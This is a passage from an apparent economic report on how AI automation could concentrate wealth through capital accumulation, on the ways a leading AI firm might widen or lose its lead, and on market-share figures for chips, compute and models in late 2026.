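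In Patel's June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Trammell said that the labour share could also hold up if people quickly had enough of every automated good. The value of those goods could then fall faster than their quantity rose, and most spending would go to things that people want from other people. Imas has some evidence that people value human-made things more. In an experiment with real money, people paid much more for an art print made by a person than for one made by AI. When they learned that there were 500 copies, the price of the human print dropped a lot but the price of the AI print did not, so part of the premium seems to come from a feeling of contact with the artist.

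Trammell's central guess is that most income will end up going to capital, because new kinds of automated goods will keep appearing. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that once people had all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted, they would spend the rest of their money on singers, but people found many other things to buy. Neither side can settle this with today's data because nothing is fully automated yet. Even in computers and electronics, only about half of spending goes to capital when Trammell traces it back through the whole supply chain.

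### From a high capital share to an ever-wider gap

A capital share near 100% makes income as unequal as the ownership of capital, but it doesn't by itself make inequality grow forever. Trammell and Patel begin with a fully automated economy in which everybody pays the same tax rate, saves the same fraction of income and earns the same return, and nobody suffers a shock to their wealth. Inequality in this economy would settle at a high level, and they suggest a Gini coefficient for income of perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In their argument, inequality keeps growing if saving rates or returns differ persistently between people.

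If somebody earns a return r and saves a fraction s of it, their fortune grows at s × r. The ratio between two fortunes grows at the difference between their growth rates. Suppose one saver earns 20% and saves 90% of it, while another earns 15% and saves 60%. The first fortune grows at 18% and the second at 9%, so with continuous compounding the ratio doubles in 7.7 years. If they started equal, the first saver is 90 times as rich after fifty years. If both earned 20% and only their saving rates differed, the ratio would double in about twelve years. If both saved 90% and only their returns differed, it would take about fifteen.

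In today's economy, a family that saves heavily pushes returns down and wages up, which helps everybody else catch up. Full automation removes that correction and leaves most people without wages to save from. In Wossnig's simulation of an automating economy, households earn returns that differ by about five percentage points, and a household that does well one year tends to do well the next. In the version without redistribution, wealth inequality settles at a Gini of about 0.63, with the richest 1% holding about 24% of all wealth. Wage earners who save and buy shares keep inequality from growing without limit. Without their savings, much less would stop the differences in returns from widening it.

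**Unequal saving** is the easier premise to accept, because the rich have historically saved more than the poor. Why they save more hardly matters once nearly all income comes from investments, because anyone who saves more than others for long enough will end up among the rich.

**Unequal returns** are less certain. Small investors can't buy into many of the fastest-growing companies, because these stay private and sell shares only to founders, employees and large investors. Privately held firms owned 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and own 19% today, according to Trammell and Patel. They attribute the increase to the growing importance of secret technology, which outsiders find hard to value. The gap in returns would narrow if AI firms listed on the stock market while they were still growing quickly, or if AI made it cheap to value a company or pool small savings. Trammell and Patel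 think the gap is unlikely to vanish, and they can't see the poor ever earning higher returns than the rich.

The argument relies heavily on the absence of shocks, because shocks have usually ended large fortunes. Heirs spend the money, owners back the wrong business, and new entrepreneurs overtake old money. Trammell and Patel expect AI to start the new companies, so new people would stop getting rich that way. They also expect more families to set up trusts that prevent heirs from spending their inheritance, and think people might live much longer. The absence of shocks seems to be their most speculative premise, since a period of rapid technical change could easily destroy more fortunes than usual before things settle down.

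The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks the conclusion follows obviously once all the premises are stated. The unstated ones include that people survive, remain the main owners of capital and can still make sensible investment decisions when AI systems are much smarter than they are. He doubts all of these. He also doubts that anyone's claim to own a galaxy would be worth much, which depends on law and power rather than returns on capital.

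### Would ranks freeze or spread?

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a popular essay by the blogger L Rudolf L (December 2024, also known as *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*), predicts a static society. It argues that once AI does the work, nobody can rise by talent, because investors can buy equivalent talent directly. If everyone also earned the same return on capital, as in the argument that Astral Codex Ten summarises, each family would keep its place in the wealth ranking.

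Equal investment returns preserve enormous wealth gaps, and differences in saving can create new ones. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical early period in which investments grow a thousandfold in a year and everybody receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, and someone who started with $1 billion has $1 trillion. The billionaire is still 40,000 times as rich as the saver. But the saver is now 500 times as rich as a neighbour who received the same basic income and spent it all.

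This is why "frozen" is probably the wrong word. One commenter on Rudolf's essay points out that people differ in patience, so those who care more about the distant future will slowly gain wealth relative to everyone else, even if all investments earn the same return. Dividing inheritances among children has the opposite effect, because it shrinks fortunes. If each generation has four heirs, each heir's share is a sixteenth of the original fortune after two generations. If a generation is thirty years, that is equivalent to losing about 4.6% a year, which matters a great deal when returns are 5% and very little when a family's wealth grows at 18%.

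Luck can also widen gaps in wealth. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* describes a scenario in which everybody gets the same powerful AI on the same day and tells it to earn as much as possible. The agents that happen to pick better ideas in the first few minutes reinvest, enter the next most profitable market and buy up competitors. Human companies become less efficient as they grow, but an AI agent can copy itself, so it can run a company of any size. In this scenario, one conglomerate ends up owning everything worth owning, and some people have almost no shares in it.

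Luck alone can concentrate wealth, even without the conglomerate. Suppose everyone starts with equal wealth and the same growth prospects, but each person's growth varies at random from year to year by about 20 percentage points. The Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.68 after fifty years and 0.84 after a hundred. People could easily avoid this by each buying a small piece of every company, because they would then all have the same luck. In the thought experiment, cautious agents spread their bets and fall behind the luckiest ones, but it doesn't explain why people would choose to gamble.

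Trammell and Patel think that how people bet will determine who owns most wealth in the future. They rely on the Kelly rule, which gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, that stake is 20% of your wealth, and your wealth then typically grows by about 2% per bet. Staking 5% gives growth of less than 1%, and staking half loses money in the long run, even though each bet is in your favour. If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

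### Whether accumulation ever stops

Albrecht accepts that AI could make it easier to replace workers and that the capital share would then rise, but disputes how far. A lasting rise from 30% to 70% would be a huge change, though people would still earn money from work. For the share to reach 100%, either people must be worthless at every task or capital must keep growing without limit, and Albrecht thinks unlimited growth is much harder to achieve than it sounds.

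Investors add capital as long as it earns more than depreciation plus the return they require for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year. AI hardware loses value quickly. Physical wear might take 5% a year, and obsolescence from newer, better models could take another 20% to 30%. With 30% depreciation and 3% for waiting, a machine has to earn 33% of its price every year. Capital grows forever only if the next machine always earns that much, however many machines already exist. Otherwise, accumulation stops at some finite level.

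The production function with a capital weight of 1/3 supports Albrecht up to a point. As capital accumulates, returns fall towards a third of their starting level at an elasticity of 2, and towards about 69% of it at an elasticity of 4. A higher elasticity slows the fall, but in this formula no elasticity pushes returns above their starting level. If capital brings in 12% a year before depreciation now, easier substitution alone will never raise that to 33%, and the machines themselves would have to become far more productive.

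That is what Trammell and Korinek's A measures. A 33% bar means a machine must earn back its price in about three years. Robots and factories that could copy themselves in one year would clear it easily, and Albrecht's argument doesn't show that they are impossible. If next year's chip does twice the work for the same money, an investor loses half the value of the old chip to obsolescence but can buy twice as much computing with the next dollar. This loss stops when progress stops, so a mature technology would face a much lower bar.

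Recent prices also don't fit a simple account in which AI chips quickly become obsolete. In the June 2026 interview, Patel noted that renting an Nvidia H100 cost more than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had since become available. As models improved, people found more valuable things to do with the same hardware. A temporary shortage could explain part of the increase, so the increase is weak evidence about the long run.

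Even if Albrecht is right about the end point, owners gain a lot on the way. The group described earlier in the report, with 10% of the wages and half the wealth, receives 22% of national income when the capital share is 30%. At Albrecht's 70%, it would receive 38%. Albrecht's argument rules out one version of runaway accumulation, in which owners' share of income goes to 100%, but it is compatible with a very unequal society.

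It also assumes that the return savers require is always the same in the long run. If machines become more profitable, people save more until the extra profit is gone, and the whole gain eventually goes to workers as higher wages. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, families build up fortunes, but every so often one of them loses everything because an heir spends it or a business fails. That family has to start again from wages, so the economy saves less than it would if fortunes lasted forever. As a result, automation permanently raises the return on wealth.

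In Moll and colleagues' model, enough automation to raise the US capital share from 34.5% in 1980 to 43% in 2014 also raised the return on wealth from 6.5% to 7.2%. Average wages ended up about 1% lower in the long run, although output had risen by 11%. If people saved the way Albrecht assumes, the same automation would have raised wages.

In the simplest version of the model, the net capital share, which is capital's share of income after depreciation, also determines how concentrated wealth is. Wealth follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people hold a large share, and the distribution's tail index equals the net capital share. The index runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 for total concentration. At an index of 0.2, the top 1% hold about 2.5% of wealth, and at 0.95 they hold 79%. Moll and colleagues built the model for an economy where workers still matter, so the second figure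 applies it well outside its purpose. But it suggests that a very high capital share could produce extreme concentration even if fortunes kept collapsing at the usual rate.

Moll and colleagues also compared the theory with the data. A fuller version, in which investors take risks, accounts for about 75% of the increase in US top-income inequality since 1980. They estimate that the return on wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points over that time, even though safe interest rates fell. This counts against the idea that returns always come back to the same level. It doesn't prove that automation caused the rise, because growing market power could also have raised profits.

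### Who buys the output, and who pays for the machines

A common objection to runaway capital accumulation is that workers who lose their wages stop spending, so nobody buys what the robots make and owners have no reason to build more. One commenter on *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* rejects the idea of extreme wealth for this reason.

The objection leaves out investment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output and all of the income goes to owners, who spend 20 on themselves and 80 on more robots, power plants and data centres. Everything sells, mainly to people building more robots. For this reason, Patel describes the machine economy as largely a closed loop. Most people would depend on savings or transfers, but the economy's problem would be distribution rather than a lack of customers.

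Spending could still collapse if owners tried to hoard money instead of spending or investing it. Firms would be left with goods they couldn't sell, as happens in ordinary recessions, and a fast transition could make this worse. Models often rule out such a collapse by assumption. Wossnig's simulation, for instance, sets output at whatever the economy can produce and assumes that people invest whatever they don't consume, so a shortage of buyers can't occur. Long-run models like this one are therefore poor evidence that the transition would be smooth.

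Replacing workers can reduce the saving that funds automation, a less obvious problem than the loss of their spending. Some of the money for new machines comes from workers' pensions and savings accounts. If machines replace those workers too quickly, part of the money for the next round of machines disappears. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (October 2026) examine when automation no longer needs workers' savings, a point they call "breakaway".

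The model has physical capital, human labour and what Edhan and Hellman call artificial labour, meaning AI and robots that do people's work but that investors can own and build more of. Breakaway happens when savings from capital income and artificial-labour income are enough to maintain all the machines and keep automating more tasks, with no contribution from workers. This condition is B ≥ 0, where B = σK·YK + σΛ·YΛ − T. Here YK and YΛ are the two incomes, σK and σΛ are the fractions that their owners save, and T is the cost of maintaining the machines and automating more tasks.

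In a hypothetical economy with 100 units of income, physical capital earns 35, artificial labour earns 15 and workers earn 50. Those who own the capital and artificial labour save 40% of their income, workers save 5%, and continuing to automate costs 22. Owners save only 20, so automation also depends on the 2.5 that workers save. Later, artificial labour earns 35 and workers earn 30, with total income unchanged. Owners now save 28, so they can fund automation alone even if its cost has risen to 26. Automation has become self-financing only because income moved from people who save little to people who save a lot.

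Edhan and Hellman prove a stronger version of this. Automating another task can help the process pay for itself even if it reduces output, as long as it shifts enough income to owners. An economy could therefore keep automating even when doing so no longer makes it more productive. Edhan and Hellman also show that breakaway lasts only if the surplus B doesn't turn negative after shrinking to zero, which could happen if the last few tasks are very expensive to automate.

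Runaway capital accumulation does not necessarily mean the end of work. If capital earns a third of income, more artificial labour reduces total wages when its elasticity of substitution with human labour is above 3, and raises them when it is below 3. Jobs can also survive when AI can do most of their tasks. If AI can do 90% of tasks and a job consists of ten tasks picked at random, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them still needs a person. As full automation approaches, total wages may shrink because fewer jobs remain, while pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

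Edhan and Hellman don't estimate when breakaway would happen, and they hold saving rates fixed, although people might save very differently in such an economy. Breakaway doesn't by itself imply concentrated ownership, since everyone could own shares, but it removes one of the limits on concentration. Before breakaway, owners need workers' savings, and workers who save acquire a stake in the machines. Afterwards, investment can continue without those savings, and falling wages would leave many workers with little to invest. In Wossnig's simulation, the same kind of small investments keep wealth from concentrating at the top.

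## How a leading AI firm could keep extending its lead

Owners of AI companies can get richer as a group even if the leading company keeps changing. For example, an investor who holds shares in every AI company gains when the industry grows. But one firm can keep extending its lead only if being ahead helps it get further ahead.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) see a possible precedent in online platforms. A first mover attracted many competitors, and they all lost money for years because each hoped to be the survivor. Eventually most gave up, and the few that remained earned monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra attribute this to four forces: fixed costs spread over many customers, network effects, feedback from customer data, and customers' reluctance to switch. Network effects are much weaker in AI, because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. But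 a better AI model can help its maker build the next one, an advantage the platforms lacked.

### Fixed costs and the number of firms

Training a model costs the same whether ten people use it or a hundred million, and serving one more user costs little by comparison. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving a user costs $10 a year. A firm with 100 million users covers its costs in a year if each pays $20, while a firm with 10 million needs $110 from each. The larger firm can charge $30 and make $1 billion in profit, while its rival would lose $800 million at that price.

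The cost of training a competitive model keeps small firms out, but the lead widens only if that cost keeps rising. Otherwise a rival can eventually afford an equally good model. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing power for leading models had roughly tripled every year. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that a leading model cost about $100 million to train, that models in development would cost about $1 billion, and that the cost would reach $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites these figures but argues that such spending no longer protects the leaders, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that this figure leaves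 out earlier research and experiments, and that other analysts doubt DeepSeek's account of its costs.

Rising training costs matter less if the market grows as quickly. Suppose AI firms together earn $12 billion a year before paying for training, and each must spend $1 billion a year on training to stay among the leaders. The market can then support twelve leading firms. If earnings double every year and training costs triple, it can support eight firms after one year, three after three years and only one after five. If both triple, it can support twelve indefinitely. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether earnings or training costs will grow faster.

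### From sales to computing power

A firm with more sales can buy more computing power, train a better model and win still more sales. How strong this loop is depends on how many customers a better model attracts and how much a model improves with more computing power.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, use sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies, to estimate how a lead in capability affects market share. They measure capability in standard deviations across the models on sale, and the best available model gains about one standard deviation a year. If three equal AI developers each have 27% of the market and one moves ahead by 0.3 standard deviations, or three to four months of progress, its share rises to 46% and each of the others falls to about 20%.

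If all three spend the same fraction of their sales on computing power, the leader can now buy 2.3 times as much as either rival. Its lead widens only if the extra computing power makes its next model more than 0.3 standard deviations better than theirs. If the next model is only 0.2 better, the lead shrinks. OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily, so they probably react to quality more than most buyers do. Rivals can also make up for lower sales with money from investors.

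In *The AI Regime*, a working paper from the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, Moggi (2026) argues that the technology itself produces concentration. Researchers have improved AI mainly by scaling up, and computing power, data and model design work best when a firm expands them together. Ten firms with a tenth of the resources each may therefore never reach the scale at which the investment pays off. Each firm also builds on its own earlier models, data and working methods, which makes it harder for latecomers to compete. A company that owns chips, data centres, models and apps can design them to fit together. Large firms can also handle the environmental burden more easily, because they can get cheaper energy and invest more in efficiency.

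Moggi expects this concentration to last unless the gains from scaling shrink or governments change who can access computing power and data. The exception is the market for applications, where many firms compete because a small company can rent a model instead of training one. But these firms depend on suppliers who set the prices and can change the models.

This explains why there are so few leading firms better than it explains why one of them should pull away, since five companies with enormous data centres would meet all of Moggi's conditions. Moggi also doesn't estimate how large the returns to scale are. Under the scaling laws the paper cites, a firm has to multiply its computing power for each further improvement of the same size, which limits how much a richer firm gains from outspending the others.

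### What user data can and can't do

The data loop is probably the most familiar way a leading firm could extend its lead. More users produce more conversations, the firm uses these to improve its model, and the better model attracts more users. *The Memory Wars* (2025) describes a newer version, in which assistants remember each user. The assistant becomes more useful the longer somebody uses it, and anyone who switches has to start over with one that has no memory of them. The paper predicts that this will lead to a winner-take-all market.

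Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish between customer data that improves the product for everybody and data that improves it only for the customer who supplied it. In both cases, the leader's advantage depends on how quickly the product stops improving with more data. For example, an assistant might misunderstand 10% of requests after a million conversations, 5% after ten million and 4.8% after a hundred million. A firm with ten times its rival's data would then have a big advantage early on and almost none later. Hagiu, quoted in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t*, calls the idea that customer data gives an unbeatable edge "usually wrong".

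Korinek and Vipra reach a similar view of AI models, whose quality comes mostly from sources other than user data. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can even favour the firm that is behind, if the returns to more data fall quickly enough.

The loop can also benefit companies that don't have the best model. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes an assistant that answers employees' questions at the chip company NVIDIA. The assistant's developers used user feedback to fix errors, and found that small models tuned this way did at least as well as larger ones and cost less to run. Any business with its own users can do something like this, including customers of the leading AI firms.

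Memory keeps existing customers from leaving but doesn't make the product better for new ones. On its own, it would hold market shares roughly where they are. It would widen a lead only if most new users started with the leader, or if the leader used the money from its loyal customers to build a better model.

### Staff, finance and research

Researchers want good colleagues and enough computing power for ambitious experiments, so Korinek and Vipra expect a newcomer to have to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. Training more researchers takes years, so the shortage of them doesn't end quickly. This widens a lead only if the leader gains more from the people it attracts than it loses when others leave with their knowledge. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three on a popular leaderboard 17 months after he founded it.

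Investors may also offer a likely winner cheaper capital. If a leader can raise $10 billion for a data centre at 8% a year while its rival has to pay 15%, the rival pays $700 million more each year for the same data centre. But that advantage lasts only as long as investors believe in the lead. A leader can also try to cut off its rivals' funding, as OpenAI did in October 2024 when it insisted that its new investors not back competitors. Large companies still invest in competing firms, and Amazon now has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

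The research loop, or recursive self-improvement inside one firm, could be the strongest of all. Korinek and Vipra call it an "intelligence feedback loop". The leader benefits only if its models speed up its own research more than they speed up everyone else's. Rivals can buy access to a model once it is on sale, so the leader's advantage comes mainly from the time when only its own staff can use it. A firm that releases its models after three months has this advantage for three months, but it can keep it much longer by never releasing its best ones.

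Korinek and Vipra add that AI's help will speed up progress only if research does not get harder too quickly. They expect a monopoly in the extreme case where a model can improve itself without people, which fits Ord's point about winner-take-all outcomes. A lead could also widen without research accelerating, because a firm that always does research 10% faster than its rival will move a little further ahead every year.

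One disadvantage of leading is having nobody better to learn from. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes a system for teaching AI models to operate a computer, in which each round of training uses examples produced by a model. The model in training improved only a little from its own examples, but more from examples produced by a stronger model. This is one experiment on one kind of task, but it suggests that the method can help a follower with access to the leader's model more than it helps the leader.

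### What closes the gap

Followers can ask the leader's model millions of questions and train their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. The claims are still contested. Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for its Kimi K3 model.

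Taboga also explains why distillation may copy less than it seems to. The copy learns what the leader's model did in the situations that model encountered. When the copy makes a mistake, it ends up in a situation its training didn't cover, and it hasn't learned how to recover. If it has a 0.5% chance of departing from the original at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is 5% in a ten-step task, 39% in a hundred steps and over 99% in a thousand. A distilled model might therefore match the leader on short tests but fall well short on long jobs. Leading developers also hide their models' detailed reasoning, which is the most valuable part to copy, and block accounts that seem to be harvesting answers.

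Followers don't need to distil a model if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that the model learns in training, because anyone can then run it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between labs for a commercial prize. In that race, if every lab published all its findings at once, none could get ahead because they would all be working from the same point.

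Taboga doubts that published models would wipe out the leaders' profits, because customers also pay for servers, tools, support and a company they can hold to a contract. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models when Moonshot released it in July 2026, but within days the company had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand. Published weights therefore hurt a firm that sells only a model much more than one that also owns the data centres and the customer relationships, which fits Moggi's argument about owning every layer.

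A lead is worth less when customers use several suppliers. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of OpenRouter revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and that about four fifths of that lost share goes to newer models from other companies. Large companies that have tested a model and connected it to their own systems probably switch more slowly.

The race can also use up the profits that would fund the next lead. Suppose two firms compete for $10 billion in profit and each has an even chance. Each might spend up to $5 billion trying to win. If both spend the full $5 billion, the winner ends up $5 billion richer and the loser $5 billion poorer, for a combined gain of zero. If they repeat the race and each wins about half the time, neither builds up a fortune.

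A leader may be willing to spend more than its rival, though. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) found that competition between two firms tends to move towards whatever arrangement gives them the higher combined profit. Evenly matched firms often cut prices to win each other's customers, so a dominant firm and a weak one may earn more in total than two equals. In that case, the leader would lose more if its rival caught up than the rival would gain.

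In Zhang and colleagues' model of the AI race, the leader may pull further ahead or lose its lead, depending on how firms invest. When firms can adjust their investment gradually, one that is 0.3 standard deviations behind almost stops investing, while one that is 0.3 ahead invests enough to keep pace with the best available technology. When each new release has a fixed cost, two equal firms take turns in the lead. The lead changes two or three times a year if a release costs 4% to 6% of the market's annual revenue, and eight to twelve times a year if it costs less than 1%.

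### A race between two firms

Suppose firm A's model is 10 points better than firm B's, on a scale with no maximum. A's sales, data, staff and research together widen the gap by 30% a year. B copies some of what A has learned, which closes a fixed percentage of the gap each year.

| | B closes 20% a year | B closes 30% a year | B closes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
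| Gap after 5 years | 16 | 10 | 3 |
| Gap after 10 years | 26 | 10 | 1 |
| Gap after 10 years if A also gains 2 points a year from a rich parent company | 58 | 30 | 10 |

B can keep up without copying everything, as long as it closes the gap as fast as A's own advantages widen it, which here means 30% a year. If it copies a little more slowly, the gap grows without limit.

The bottom row adds an advantage that doesn't depend on A's lead, such as a parent company that always gives A more computing power. If A is 10 points ahead and B closes half the gap each year, copying takes away 5 points, A's loops add 3 and the parent company adds 2, so A's lead stays at 10 points indefinitely.

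A lucky discovery can also change who leads. A discovery worth 5 points in the fifth year would put B ahead if the gap is 3 points, but leave it far behind if the gap is 16. Copying alone never puts B ahead, but fast copying narrows the gap, which makes it easier for a discovery to do so.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries, one about six months behind the other. The faster knowledge spreads from the leading country, the sooner that country would lose its lead if it stopped work.

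Data from real AI companies suggest that gaps have been closing. Zhang and colleagues studied 47 cases in which a company's own release improved its position relative to the five leading developers. The average advantage was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of the release, 0.33 six months later and 0.20 after a year. They estimate that such a lead shrinks by about half each year, with an uncertainty range of 16% to 76%. Some of that shrinkage comes from rivals' own research rather than copying. In the example, for A's lead to halve in a year while its loops still added 30%, B would have to close about 80% of the gap.

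These data cover only released models. If a firm keeps its best model for its own research, the data won't include the gap that matters most, and rivals can't copy the model by asking it questions.

### One winner, a stable few or turnover

A single firm is most likely to stay ahead if its best models greatly speed up its research and it keeps them to itself, so that rivals can neither buy access to them nor train on their outputs. The leader would also benefit if training costs grew faster than the market, because this would drive out firms that might otherwise catch up. User data and cheap finance seem too weak to secure a lasting lead on their own.

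**A stable few** firms are likely to lead when newcomers can't afford to compete but the leading firms learn from one another quickly enough to keep the gaps between them small. Different customers, tools and parent companies can then keep each of them in business. This outcome best fits the evidence so far, because Zhang and colleagues find that the same few developers stay on top while individual models lose their share of sales within months.

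Turnover among leaders requires that training cost little relative to the size of the market, that customers switch easily, and that discoveries often come from outside the leading firm. The industry had some of this early on. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. A little over a year later, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4.

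One AI firm could still come to dominate the market even though competition is fierce today. Online platforms also competed for years before most of them gave up, and the research loop may only be starting to matter.

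## How concentrated the AI industry is in late 2026

No single company dominates every layer of the AI industry in late 2026. Nvidia supplies most of the chips, five large companies own most of the computing power, and Anthropic and OpenAI receive most of what businesses pay to build AI models into their own software. The available figures are based on chips in one layer, dollars in another and customers in a third, so a 71% share of one layer may mean less control than a 55% share of another.

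### Chips

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Its profit was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and its gross margin was 74.8%, which means it charges about four times what its products cost to make. Strong competition would normally push this margin down. Part of the margin pays for research, though, and part probably comes from a chip shortage that may not last.

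Nvidia's market share depends on what counts as the market. The economist Wray (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts it at about 94% of the chips needed for AI, but its share of all AI computing power must be lower. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Who owns the world's compute?* that Google holds about 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself. Those chips make up about 19% of the total, which leaves at most 81% for Nvidia, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei also make AI chips.

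Nvidia has led this layer throughout the boom. Its most serious rivals, Google and Amazon, design their own chips but now also buy Nvidia's, and they rent out both kinds. Nvidia is expanding beyond chips and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The deal fits Moggi's argument that large AI companies gain by owning several layers.

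### Computing power

Epoch AI compares owners of AI chips by converting every chip into a common unit, the speed of one Nvidia H100. On this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known in the industry as hyperscalers, together owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Google was the largest owner, with about a quarter of the total, and Meta had about 10%. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, and their share had fallen.

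Nobody publishes a full list of AI chip owners, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership by starting from chipmakers' accounts and dividing the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' figures and press reports. The direction of the change is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

Nvidia's latest sales suggest that the hyperscalers' share may have stopped rising. They bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data centre products Nvidia sold in the October quarter, or 56%. Sales to other customers grew by 195% in a year while the total grew by 110%, which implies that the hyperscalers' share of these sales was about 69% a year earlier. The shift may exaggerate how far control is spreading, because some of the smaller cloud companies buying more chips rent them to the hyperscalers. The figures also exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for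 themselves.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Many of the other chips run older systems, such as the ones that choose posts and advertisements on Instagram.

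This could change quickly. In an illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. This couldn't continue for much longer, because two companies that already use most of the world's AI chips can't keep growing faster than the total supply.

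Competing AI developers also rent computing power to each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use one of xAI's data centres and part of another. Such deals make it harder for one developer to cut off another's access to computing power, at least while the owner prefers the rental income.

### Models

Developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Customers usually pay by the token, a word or piece of a word. The fullest figures on this market come from *2026* (2026), a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that owns part of Anthropic. Menlo estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

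Menlo's report is based on a September 2026 survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American businesses, according to the Chinese journalist 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. A survey of that size can't measure shares to the nearest percentage point, and Menlo gains if Anthropic looks strong. But Anthropic also leads in revenue, with $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

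Anthropic and OpenAI are much closer when measured by number of customers. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) uses payments data from Ramp, which provides cards and expense software to businesses. In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. The data cover more than 85,000 American businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), but Ramp's customers may not be typical of American businesses as a whole.

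In Kharazian's data, 1% of businesses bring in 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The median business spends about $16 per employee per month on AI, while the median among the top 1% spends $10,200. A developer can therefore earn most of the revenue with only slightly more customers than its rivals, if it wins the heaviest spenders. It could also lose that revenue quickly, because those spenders are mostly technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital, and a bad year for start-ups would hurt them all at once.

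#### Have the leaders changed?

The lead in AI models has changed several times. OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead in 2023, but Anthropic now earns more than OpenAI. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of the OpenRouter marketplace at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. A third company may be joining the leaders again. In October 2026, 6.3% of Ramp's customers paid SpaceXAI, the merged company that now makes xAI's models, up from 4.1% a month before.

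Individual businesses switch models less than this turnover suggests. Demirer and colleagues also studied companies that use models through Microsoft's cloud. The share using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those still sent over 90% of their requests to a single model. They seem to be trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work among suppliers. New customers and a few large ones that switch could account for much of the turnover.

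#### Cheap models and expensive ones

AI companies have competed fiercely on price. By the end of 2025, a model as good as the best of 2023 cost about a thousand times less, according to Demirer and colleagues. The average price customers paid per token hardly changed over that period, because they kept switching to better models. More recently the average has fallen too, by 21% in one month in Kharazian's November data.

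Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models of the same ability, and the best of them are not far behind the leaders in quality. Their share of the tokens used by American businesses rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Their low prices explain this. 岳 gives an average of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, and at those prices 19% of the tokens account for about 4% of spending.

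If people choose models mainly by ability, the best developers can earn nearly all the revenue while a large and growing share of the work goes through open models that nobody controls. Chinese developers receive 89% of what American businesses spend on open models, with 61% going to Moonshot's Kimi alone, so even the cheap end of the market has a clear leader. But anyone with enough computing power can run Kimi, and competition among hosts keeps its price down.

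#### Applications

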